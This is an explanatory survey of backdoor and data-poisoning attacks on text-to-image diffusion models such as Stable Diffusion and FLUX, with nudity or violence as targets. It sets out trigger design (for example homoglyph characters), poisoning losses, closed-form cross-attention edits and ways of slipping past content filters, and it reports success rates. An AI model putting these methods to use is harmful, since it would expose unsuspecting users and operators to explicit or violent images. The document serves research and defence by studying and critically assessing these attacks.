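# Backdoors that make text-to-image diffusion models produce nudity or violence, and how their success is measured

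## What is a backdoor in a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples. Both are diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise step by step. Their developers have published the weights (the numbers fixed by training) of many versions, so anyone can download a copy, change it and pass it on. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into such a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a character, a word, a phrase, a meaning or a mark in an image. The content the attacker wants to appear is called the target. When the target is nudity or violence, people may receive it without asking for it.

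### From prompt to image

Given the prompt "A dog on the bench", Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, first runs its text encoder. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder is called CLIP. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a newer image model, recounts that CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to place a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" near each other. Nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

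The denoiser generates the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion follows. Its denoiser is a U-Net, a type of neural network, and works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because full-size pixels would require far more computation. The process starts from random noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates how much of the current latent is noise, and the sampling procedure removes some of that noise. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where each region of the emerging image draws on the text embeddings most relevant to it.

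The prompt's pull on the image has a simple formula, which Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, give in their account of Stable Diffusion. The denoiser makes one noise estimate with the prompt's embedding c and another with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

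The guidance scale s is at least 1, and a larger value makes the image follow the prompt more closely. The denoiser uses the embedding c at every step, so someone who controls c can change the whole image without modifying the denoiser.

After the last denoising step, an image decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Some installations then run a safety checker, a filter that inspects the finished image and withholds it if it looks unsafe.

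Newer models keep this outline but change the parts. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists one text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two in SDXL and FLUX, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. The encoder usually added is T5, a language model from Google. CLIP handles broad visual concepts and style well but struggles with complex spatial arrangements and with lettering inside the picture, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). T5 represents the prompt in more detail. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 3 is also different. It is a transformer that keeps separate weights for text and image and joins the two streams when it computes attention. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used ready-made text encoders and kept them frozen during training, so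 a model of this kind combines parts from different makers.

Users modify the assembled model further. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, takes fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small extra matrices beside them. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000, according to *LoRA* (2021). Users can share the adapter as a small separate file. A ControlNet is an additional network that lets the user guide the denoiser with an image, such as a sketch of outlines or a stick figure in a certain pose.

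### The two requirements

Chen and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with a harmless example in which an attacker has altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The trigger is a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to a Latin one. The prompt "A dog on the bench" produces a dog on a bench when typed entirely in Latin letters, but a bird on a bench when one letter is replaced with its Cyrillic lookalike. A person cannot see the difference, but the two letters have different codes in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so the encoder receives different tokens. The altered encoder has been trained to give the triggered prompt an encoding close to the one a clean encoder would give a prompt about a bird. The denoiser works normally, but it draws a bird because it receives that encoding.

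*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) formally defined what such an attack must achieve, though for networks that label images. In its scenario, a user sends a network's specification to an outside trainer and gets trained weights back. Because she does not fully trust the trainer, she accepts the network only if its accuracy on her private test data reaches a threshold a*. The attacker, without having seen the test data, must return a network that reaches a* but gives a different answer from an honestly trained network on inputs that contain the trigger.

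Both requirements carry over to image generation, but "normal output" is harder to define because a prompt such as "a dog on a bench" has countless acceptable pictures, whereas a labelled photograph has one right answer. Here it means that, on clean prompts, the backdoored model makes images about as good and as faithful to the prompt as the clean model does. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, calls this the model's utility and calls its performance on triggered prompts specificity.

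A backdoor's target can be a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object, or a style. Nudity and violence can take more than one of these forms. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) distinguishes a backdoor that replaces the user's prompt with a hidden description from one that keeps the prompt and adds an attribute to it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) targets nudity and violence with a method meant to add the attribute and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

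When a backdoor sits in the text encoder, it can change the output for prompts without the trigger more than the usual averages suggest. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) reproduced the method of Struppek and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with black-and-white photography as the target. Without any trigger in the prompt, the backdoored model could return a colour picture when asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat. Chen and Zhu measured the damage as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoored encoders' embeddings of the same prompt. On average, embeddings of prompts close in meaning to the target shifted 9.4 times as far as those of matched neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurred style and 1.5 when it was a dog.

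General test sets contain few prompts near any one target, so the change hardly affects an average over thousands of captions. Chen and Zhu studied styles and objects, and their ratios may not hold for nudity. If the pattern carries over, the prompts to check would be innocent ones close to the target, such as prompts for beachwear or figure drawing.

### Three things that a backdoor is not

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a filter. It is used on the model as its developer released it, usually by someone who wants the blocked image. Struppek and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which happens before or during training, from adversarial inputs, which are used on a model that is already trained. Gu and colleagues compared adversarial inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has sabotaged. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks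 are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently.

An uncensored fine-tune is a model that someone has trained to draw nudity on request and openly offers for that purpose. Its users choose it for that reason. It has no trigger, and anyone can see what it does by trying a few plain prompts.

The line between backdoors and poisoning is harder to draw. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built a tool that artists could use to punish companies that scrape their work without permission. It produces images that look ordinary to people but train a model to draw the wrong thing for a word. With 50 such images aimed at the word "car", SDXL was highly likely to draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. So few images are enough because even a training set of hundreds of millions contains relatively few images of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic,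 a widely used training set, 92% of the concepts that Shan and colleagues counted each appear in less than 0.04% of the captions.

Shan and colleagues distinguish Nightshade, their poisoning method, from backdoors because it needs no trigger and spoils everyday prompts for all users. Chen and Zhu classify it as a backdoor and treat the poisoned word as its trigger. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it also reflects a practical difference. Anyone who types "car" into a model poisoned on that word sees the damage at once, so the model doesn't meet the requirement that a backdoored model otherwise produce normal output.

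### Who supplies it, who sets it off, who is harmed

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and to whom. For backdoored image generators, it begins with the part the attacker supplies.

The attacker with the least access can only contribute training data. Shan and colleagues report that developers collect between 500 million and 5 billion captioned images from the web with little moderation, and that they often continue training existing models on new data. An attacker can therefore post images with chosen captions and hope that a scraper collects them.

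Other attackers distribute a model component that already contains the backdoor. Struppek and colleagues consider a tampered text encoder that spreads through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository. They note that applications usually use the encoder without further training, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive retraining. Hugging Face, which runs a public hub for sharing models, lists more than 10,000 pipelines for its Diffusers library. These typically consist of separate parts, such as a text encoder and a U-Net, so users can routinely replace one part. Chen and colleagues implanted working backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 with small adapters that amounted to less than 0.2% of the text encoders' parameters.

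An attacker can also supply the whole checkpoint, which is the model's saved weights. Zhai and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A customer may pay an untrustworthy firm to train the model, or may download a released model and fine-tune it briefly on private data. Both are common because few people can afford to train such a model from scratch.

Finally, an attacker can put the backdoor in the code that runs the model, as Briglia and colleagues did. A repository can include its own model definition alongside the weights, and the user's computer executes that definition when it loads the model. Reputable companies also distribute models this way, so a user has little reason to be suspicious of a request to run this code. The attacker doesn't need the training data or access to the service that later runs the model.

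Someone must then put the trigger into a prompt. The attacker may do this deliberately. Zhai and colleagues mention a backdoor that evades a pornography filter because the triggered prompt reads as natural text. A user may also include the trigger unknowingly, by copying a prompt from a stranger or using a tool that expands short prompts. Chen and colleagues consider both routes realistic, since an odd character or rare string can remain in the final prompt. If the trigger is an ordinary word or a topic, the user may type it on their own.

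Who is harmed depends on who enters the trigger. If an attacker enters it on somebody else's service, the operator is harmed because its system has produced images that its rules forbid. If a user copies a prompt that contains the trigger, that user is harmed first. Struppek and colleagues observe that a single violent or explicit image may affect a person mentally, depending on age, character and cultural background. The evidence for these routes comes from laboratory demonstrations and from reasoning about how people share software. Briglia and colleagues, for instance, kept their compromised demonstration model in a private repository and did not release it.

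### "Open models can do this anyway"

A person with a copy of an open model can switch off the safety checker or download an uncensored version, so it is not obvious why anyone would use a hidden trigger.

The objection is right about someone who wants explicit images and runs the model at home, because a backdoor gives that person nothing. A backdoor matters to people and services that did not seek such images and took reasonable steps to avoid them. Suppose a company builds a colouring-book app for children on a downloaded model. Before launch, it runs 10,000 ordinary prompts and finds no nudity. A backdoored model would pass this test just as a clean one would, because none of the prompts contains the trigger. An uncensored model would fail the test, and a jailbreak would require a user who was trying to get explicit images. Briglia and colleagues assume a victim like this company, who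 checks the model with standard benchmarks and looks through the repository before deployment.

A tampered text encoder can only steer the denoiser towards images that the denoiser can already produce. Struppek and colleagues therefore suggest careful filtering of the training data as a possible defence, but add that filtering large datasets without human supervision is not easy. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used automatic detectors to remove explicit images before training. How much explicit content a backdoor adds therefore depends on the underlying model, and a count of explicit images produced with the trigger means little without the clean model's count for comparison.

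### From street signs to several encoders

This research began in 2017 with Gu and colleagues, who altered a network so that it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. Struppek and colleagues extended the idea to text-to-image models in 2022 by putting a backdoor in the text encoder. Over the next few months, two other attacks, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, hid triggers in the starting noise of diffusion models that take no prompt. In May 2023, Zhai and colleagues put text triggers into the denoiser of Stable Diffusion. The Struppek and Zhai papers both warned of pornographic output, but their attack experiments used harmless targets such as patches, objects and styles. Later attacks targeted models with several text encoders. In 2025, an attack called TWIST turned dogs into cats on FLUX by altering one of its two text encoders, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues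 tested every combination of the three in Stable Diffusion 3. Also in 2026, Briglia and colleagues used nudity and violence as the targets of attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

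## How does poisoned training data tie a trigger to prohibited images?

A diffusion model learns what words depict from pairs of images and captions, so an attacker who can add pairs to its training set can teach it a false association. In the simplest version, the attacker inserts the trigger into ordinary captions and pairs them with pictures of the target. During normal training on the mixed data, the model learns the trigger as it would any other word, from what the accompanying pictures have in common.

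### Why ordinary training is enough

During training, a program compresses each image into a latent z, adds random noise to it and has the denoiser estimate that noise. It then adjusts the denoiser's weights to make the error smaller. The quantity that training minimises is called the loss, and Zhai and colleagues give the standard one for Stable Diffusion:

L = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖² ]

Here ε is the noise that the program added and t is the step, which sets how much noise there is. The noisy latent is z_t, and c is the embedding of the caption. The denoiser's estimate is ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights. The double bars and the square give the squared error, and E means the average over all image-caption pairs, noise samples and steps. The noisy latent is a weighted sum of image and noise:

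z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases.

The training loss does not depend on whether a caption is true of its picture. Predicting an average gives the lowest average squared error, and given the noisy latent z_t, the image and the noise can each be calculated from the other. The best possible denoiser therefore steers towards the average of the training images that fit both z_t and the caption. When there is a lot of noise, z_t holds almost no information about the image, so the prediction depends mostly on the caption. If every training caption with the trigger came with a picture of the target, the best prediction for a triggered caption is the target.

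The same reasoning explains why clean prompts can keep working. With a poison rate p, the loss splits into two parts:

L = (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_poisoned

A denoiser that can tell triggered captions from clean ones can make both parts small at once, whatever the value of p. In this idealised case, the poison rate affects how quickly the model learns the backdoor but not what it finally learns. In practice, training stops early and networks generalise imperfectly, so the rate still matters.

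The trigger confines the target to some prompts. Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, blended logos into training images without tying them to any particular text, and the resulting models added the logos without a trigger.

### BadT2I and text triggers in Stable Diffusion

Zhai and colleagues presented their attack, BadT2I, in 2023 as part of what they call the first systematic investigation of backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) used it as their test case in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*. Although the BadT2I paper has "data poisoning" in its title, the attacker it describes not only supplies data but also controls the training and adds terms to the loss.

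BadT2I has three kinds of target. The pixel version trains the model on images with a fixed patch in a corner, so that it adds the patch to the pictures it generates. The object version replaces one thing with another, such as a dog with a cat. For this version, Zhai and colleagues took captioned pictures of cats and rewrote the captions to mention dogs and include the trigger. The style version makes the picture look like, say, a watercolour.

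The object and style versions learn from a frozen copy of the clean model. For the style target, the extra loss is

L_style = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_style)‖² ]

where ε̂ is the estimate of the frozen copy. The new model sees a caption with the trigger, and training pushes its estimate towards the one the clean copy makes for the same caption with the style named openly. A second term keeps the new model close to the clean copy on captions without the trigger. A person who can only contribute images to somebody else's training set has neither of these tools.

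On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate (ASR) was 88.5% to 98.8% for the three patches, 65.8% and 73.0% for the two object swaps, and 60.1% to 75.7% for the three styles. Zhai and colleagues measured ASR with classifiers they trained for each kind of backdoor. Image quality on clean prompts barely changed. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are better, was 12.97 for the clean model and between 12.75 and 13.44 for the backdoored ones.

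Zhai and colleagues also found signs that the model had learned an association between meanings. The dog-to-cat model drew a kitten for a triggered prompt about a puppy, although its training captions did not include the word "puppy". Cross-attention maps showed that attention to the trigger was concentrated on the patch in the patch model, and on features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as whiskers and ears, in the dog-to-cat model.

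Plain poisoning, with the pixel target and no extra loss term, also created the backdoor, which reproduced the patch more accurately as the poison rate rose. But it was less accurate than the full method, and clean image quality was worse at every setting compared. With plain poisoning, when the trigger was a phrase made of common words, prompts containing only some of those words also produced the patch. Changing the extra loss term fixed this.

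None of these experiments used nudity or violence, and a patch in the corner is much simpler to learn than a change to the whole scene. In their results, the best patch and the best object or style differed by more than 20 percentage points.

### A mark in the guide image

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) used a prohibited target and trained with only the standard loss. They put the backdoor in a ControlNet. The guide image in this case is a drawing of outlines, and the trigger is a mark in that drawing, so the user's prompt can be ordinary.

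To make each poisoned pair, they placed a small logo on a photograph and extracted the outlines of the marked photograph, including those of the logo. They then paired these outlines with an explicit picture instead of the photograph. They used the same picture in every poisoned pair and describe it only as NSFW ("not safe for work").

Training left Stable Diffusion's own weights frozen and changed only the ControlNet, which adds its own contribution to the noise estimate at each step:

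ε_θ(z_t, t, c) = ε_backbone(z_t, t, c) + ε_φ(z_t, t, c)

The backdoor is therefore in the second term, which normally guides the picture along the user's outlines but pulls each step towards the explicit picture when the logo is present. The effect of changing the ControlNet's weight, which users can set on a scale up to 1, fits this account. Even with the trigger present, the average score from the NSFW detector was close to zero at weights below about 0.4, and it rose steeply above 0.5 in most settings.

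Lapid and Dubin used two image collections: ImageNet, with photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and CelebA-HQ, with portraits of celebrities. From each they drew 1,000 images for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. An output counted as a success only if an NSFW detector flagged it and it also resembled the target picture. They report these success rates:

| Images | Model | ASR at 1% poison | ASR at 5% poison | ASR at 10% poison |
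|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker supplied ten poisoned pairs for every thousand clean ones. The success rate was 90% or more in three of the four combinations. It was only 64% in the fourth, portraits on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper's conclusion reports more than 90% at this poisoning rate without qualification.

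More poison did not always raise the rate. For portraits on Stable Diffusion 2, the rate fell from 98% to 74% and then rose to 92%. For ImageNet on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was lower at 10% poison than at 5%. The small test set can't account for the drop on portraits, because the plausible ranges for the two true rates are far apart. With 100 test images, a measured 98% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 93% and 99%, and a measured 74% with one between about 65% and 82%.

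They cover only the variation from the choice of test images, though. Results can also vary between training runs, because the random noise, the order of the images and the choice of pairs to poison all differ. Lapid and Dubin report no repeat runs and no margins of error, so each cell of the table describes a single trained ControlNet. They also stopped training once all 50 validation images succeeded, so ControlNets at different poison rates may have trained for different lengths of time. The table is good evidence that ten poisoned pairs can be enough, but it can't establish how success depends on the poison rate.

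In follow-up tests, the NSFW score for portraits on Stable Diffusion 2 levelled off at about 0.7 even with the strongest version of the trigger. The researchers suggest that the trigger is inherently weaker on this model when the images are faces. But all the follow-up tests used ControlNets trained with 5% of the data poisoned, and the same combination of model and faces had reached 98% with only 1% poisoned, so one unlucky training run would explain the weak result equally well.

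The study also lacks a clean model to compare with. Lapid and Dubin say that, without the trigger, the poisoned ControlNets are indistinguishable from an unpoisoned one, but their table of image-quality scores has rows only for the three poison rates. Because every poisoned pair contained the same picture, a high success rate could mean that the ControlNet memorised that picture. The experiment did not test whether a trigger can make a ControlNet produce varied explicit images that fit the user's scene.

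### Ten samples, with harmless targets

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, claim a success rate of over 90% with only ten poisoned samples. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1 with small adapters. Their triggers were everyday nouns that fit naturally into a prompt. These are harder to implant because the model already strongly associates such nouns with their usual appearance.

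To overcome that, they altered the target pictures before training to raise their CLIP similarity to the triggered prompt. The changes were small enough for the pictures to look much the same to a person. They raised the target pictures' similarity from between 0.18 and 0.26 to between 0.67 and 0.83, far above the 0.31 to 0.34 of genuine pictures for these prompts.

Dai and colleagues mention sexually explicit and violent images as possible targets, but they tested neither. Their targets were a chessboard, a plain yellow square and three detailed pictures that combined typical features of fruit, mammals or vehicles. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the detailed pictures on all three models, 70% to 100% of the time with the chessboard, and 40% to 70% with the yellow square. The claim of over 90% success holds for the detailed pictures, but the average over all 27 combinations of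 model, trigger and target is 81%.

Each of these percentages comes from ten generated images, so seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. The test for success was also lenient, because an output counted if CLIP rated it more similar to the target than to the clean model's image for the clean prompt. An output could pass without looking much like the target.

Their comparison with unaltered pictures is more relevant to nudity. Ten mismatched pairs with unaltered images gave success rates of 30% to 100% for the detailed pictures but failed completely for the yellow square. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to how much recognisable content a picture has, since the model may already have been trained on similar features. By that reasoning, a nude figure should be among the easier targets for any model trained on many of them, though their experiments did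 not test this.

The triggers were also less precise than the term "trigger word" suggests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompts without the trigger noun never produced the target, but when Dai and colleagues replaced the noun with a related one, the backdoor still fired sometimes, and more often the closer the two nouns were in meaning. This resembles the result with Zhai and colleagues' puppy. An association learned from a few examples spreads to related words, so people who never type the exact trigger may still see the target.

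### Poisoned pairs whose captions are true

The attacks described so far rely on false captions, which a defender can look for. A person reviewing the data, or a program that scores how well each caption fits its picture, should detect an explicit photograph captioned as a dog on a bench. Researchers call these dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the caption still describes what a person sees in the picture.

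*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a CVPR 2026 paper, presents what it calls the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. The poisoned images contain nearly imperceptible noise. The trigger is a combination of word choice and sentence structure, so a triggered caption is still an ordinary sentence with its original meaning. The paper claims the attack evades defences including commercial content filters.

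The paper's abstract does not name its targets, but an unsigned summary on the website Paper Notes lists three, all tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5: a woman becomes a nude woman, tableware becomes a handgun, and a person becomes a skeleton. Only the first is clearly nudity, and none is a violent scene. According to the summary, the added noise moves the image's latent towards that of a target picture while barely changing the visible image. This would work because the loss is computed on latents, so the denoiser would train on the shifted latent even if a reviewer saw only a woman on the telephone.

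The summary gives human-judged success rates of 99.4% for nudity, 99.1% for the handgun and 93.1% for the skeleton. Elsewhere it gives 97.2% for nudity, which is also the average of the three, so one of its tables may be wrong. For two dirty-label attacks with the same nudity target, it gives 97.8% and 99.9%. If those numbers are right, honest captions barely reduce the attack's success rate. About 1.4% of the training set was poisoned, or 50 of roughly 3,650 pairs. Three people inspected 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 150 clean ones and judged every poisoned image consistent with its caption. These details are second-hand and need checking against the full paper.

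### What a poison rate means at different scales

A poison rate is hard to interpret without the size of the training set. In a set of 1,000 images, 1% is ten images, which one person can easily prepare. Shan and colleagues describe web-scale collections of 500 million to 5 billion images, where 1% is 5 million to 50 million images. Jha and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained it on part of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image-text pairs. Ten poisoned pairs in five billion would be one in 500 million.

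Dai and colleagues use this arithmetic to criticize an earlier attack, which needed a 5% poison rate for an 85% success rate. They call that a serious obstacle when models train on millions or billions of samples. But their own fine-tuning set held ten poisoned pairs and three clean ones, a poison rate of about 77%. The attacker in their scenario assembles the whole set and does the training. The result therefore shows that someone can backdoor a model with very few samples before passing it on, but not that ten poisoned pairs would have the same effect in a large dataset assembled by someone else.

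Lapid and Dubin's study has a similar ambiguity. In their formal threat model, the attacker controls a few training examples but takes no part in the training. Yet they also assume that people download finished ControlNets, of which Hugging Face hosted more than 1,100 versions. An attacker who trains and uploads a ControlNet can use as much poisoned data as they like. The low poison rates matter when someone else unknowingly trains on community images that include a few poisoned ones.

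It is much less certain whether such an attack would work on pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Measuring the poisoned pairs as a percentage of the whole corpus probably overstates the difficulty. If the trigger is a rare string, hardly any clean captions contain it, so there is little clean data to counteract the poisoned pairs. Shan and colleagues made a related argument about ordinary words, most of which appear in only a tiny share of captions.

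Pretraining also differs from fine-tuning in ways that favour the defender. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images goes through the same pairs many times, while a pretraining run over billions of images repeats each one far less often. Developers may also filter out explicit pictures before pretraining, as Stable Diffusion 3's developers did, and a search for duplicates would find one target picture that recurs under many captions. A clean-label attack is meant to get past the filter for explicit pictures, but the one described above was a fine-tuning experiment with a few thousand images. Zhai et al., Lapid et al. and Dai et al. also started with trained models. Their success rates apply to people who fine-tune on data they have not checked, or who download the resulting model. None of the three groups estimated how many poisoned images a pretraining corpus would need.

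## How can a trigger be built into the weights or code of a model?

An attacker who has a copy of a model can alter the part that connects words to pictures and distribute the altered copy, without having to poison anyone else's training data. Researchers have built backdoors into the text encoder, the cross-attention layers that bring its output into the denoiser, the rest of the denoiser, and the code that runs these parts. The choice of location determines how much the attacker must change and how well the backdoor distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones.

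### The text encoder

Rickrolling the Artist, an attack by Struppek and colleagues, starts with two identical copies of Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. One copy, called the teacher, stays fixed, while the other, called the student, is trained further and becomes the backdoored encoder.

One loss creates the backdoor:

L_backdoor = average over v of d( E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t) )

Here E is the teacher, which is the clean encoder, and Ẽ is the student. An ordinary caption is v, v ⊕ t is the same caption with the trigger in it, and y is a description of the target. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, so the loss is lowest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The student learns to encode a triggered caption the way the teacher would encode the target description.

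A second loss keeps clean prompts in place:

L_utility = average over w of d( E(w), Ẽ(w) )

The captions w contain no trigger, and L_utility grows as the student's encoding of them moves away from the teacher's. Training minimises L_utility + β · L_backdoor, where β sets the balance between the two losses.

If y is always the same description, every triggered prompt leads to the same scene. To add an attribute instead, Struppek and colleagues set y to the caption with one word replaced by the attribute, so the encoding keeps the rest of the caption. With violence as the attribute, the user would get the scene they asked for with violence in it.

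The denoiser and the image decoder stay unchanged. The attacker needs the clean encoder and a collection of English sentences, but doesn't need images, the encoder's original training data or knowledge of the system in which the victim will use it. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes. Struppek and colleagues also put 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and used that encoder without further changes in an image search tool. The search then returned pictures close to the target descriptions, so the backdoor can also work in products that don't generate images.

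The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture when only one character was replaced, and it sometimes failed to add attributes to subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities. The utility loss also protects clean prompts only on average. Few general captions are close in meaning to any one target, so training does little to preserve the encodings of prompts that are. This may explain the large shifts near the target that Chen and Zhu measured.

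The same training can also remove a concept. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as the triggers and an empty text as the replacement, which stopped those words from producing explicit images. Prompts that imply nudity without naming it, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce nude images.

### The cross-attention layers

An attacker can also change how the denoiser uses the text encoder's output, without changing the encoder itself. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, each cross-attention layer multiplies the text embedding c by two matrices to get the keys K = W_k c and the values V = W_v c. The keys determine how strongly each region of the image draws on each token, and the values are what the region receives. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes only these matrices, which hold 2.2% of the U-Net's parameters. The text encoder still encodes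 the trigger correctly, but the altered matrices turn that encoding into the keys and values of the target.

For each original matrix W, the attack looks for the new matrix W* that minimises

‖W* c_trigger − W c_target‖² + λ ‖W* − W‖²

The first term is small when the new matrix sends the trigger close to where the old one sent the target. The second, weighted by λ, penalises changes to the matrix. Both are squared errors, so the minimum has an exact ("closed-form") formula, like the best-fitting line through a set of points. The attacker needs access to the denoiser's weights but no images, captions or training, and the whole edit took about a second.

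Editing a matrix to change how it maps one embedding also affects others that point in a similar direction. Under the formula, the edit shifts any other embedding in proportion to its dot product with the trigger's. An embedding of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the trigger's gets half the shift, and one at right angles gets none. If the trigger were the phrase "red bicycle", the words "red" and "bicycle" could each partly activate the backdoor.

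Wang and colleagues therefore add a protected list of the words in the trigger phrase. For each word, another squared-error term penalises any change in the keys and values that the word produces on its own. In their sample images, the separate words gave normal pictures with this list but could set off the backdoor without it. Only the general penalty λ protects synonyms and related phrases, which are not on the list. When the researchers made that penalty very weak, the model stopped working normally. *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack of the same type, adds a constraint meant to keep the edit from affecting the model's clean knowledge.

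If the victim trains the model further, this can in principle remove a backdoor made by editing the weights. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored model on captioned Pokémon pictures and found that the trigger still worked after 1,500 steps. They report a success rate at that point of up to 90% in their introduction but up to 80% in their results section. The test was also a mild one, because their trigger was an adjective followed by the word "cat", and training on Pokémon captions would do little to correct what the model draws for it.

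They state that the method applies to any text-to-image model because it edits cross-attention layers, but they demonstrated it on Stable Diffusion, with version 1.5 as the default. By contrast, Stable Diffusion 3's transformer updates the text vectors from block to block, so later blocks no longer receive the encoder's original embedding of the trigger. A single formula based on that embedding would not work there without changes.

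### The rest of the denoiser

Training the denoiser takes the most compute. BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, changes all of the roughly 860 million parameters of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) presents a general framework that covers diffusion models with and without prompts and works with several sampling procedures. Later papers describe its text-triggered version differently. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the backdoor as being in a LoRA adapter, while *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists the whole U-Net and the text encoder as altered. The difference matters to users because a backdoored adapter can be used with an entirely genuine base model.

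BadBlocks trains only a small part of the network. A U-Net shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it through upsampling blocks. Wu and colleagues froze nearly everything except selected layers in the upsampling half, then trained on poisoned data with the standard loss. This changed about 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters, or 1.7%. The last upsampling block was especially important. *STEDiff* also reports redundancy in backdoor attacks on diffusion models, which usually need considerable time and memory to fine-tune the model.

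Wu and colleagues report success rates of 99.8% to almost 100% on three models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. FID on clean prompts rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on version 1.5 and fell from 24.74 to 22.23 on version 2.1. They measured success by the output's similarity to a target picture. Adding nudity or violence to whatever scene the prompt describes is a different task, and a small part of the network that is enough to produce a target picture may not be enough for it.

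Attackers can also exploit personalisation methods, which people normally use to teach a model a new concept, such as their own dog, from a few photographs and a name. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that these methods create a backdoor if the photographs do not match the name. They compared two versions. The first adds a new entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and leaves the denoiser frozen. The new entry has no earlier meaning, and the denoiser never receives its embedding if the prompt does not contain it.

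The second version leaves the encoder frozen and trains the denoiser to link existing tokens to the new pictures. Suppose the name contains the word "dog" and the pictures show a car. The denoiser has already learned what a dog looks like, and the old meaning interferes with the new one, so a triggered prompt sometimes produces the car and sometimes a dog. Huang and colleagues found this version less effective and recommend the first to anyone studying the threat.

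Wang and colleagues compared EvilEdit with three earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion. Each attack was meant to make the model generate a zebra when the prompt contained the trigger, and a classifier checked 1,000 images generated from such prompts for each attack.

| Attack | Part changed | Parameters changed | ASR | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | None | 0 | 0% | 16.16 |
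| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 123 million | 98.4% | 17.11 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 19 million | 100% | 16.29 |
| BadT2I | Whole U-Net | 860 million | 47.5% | 16.52 |
| Personalisation | Whole U-Net | 860 million | 69.8% | 21.06 |

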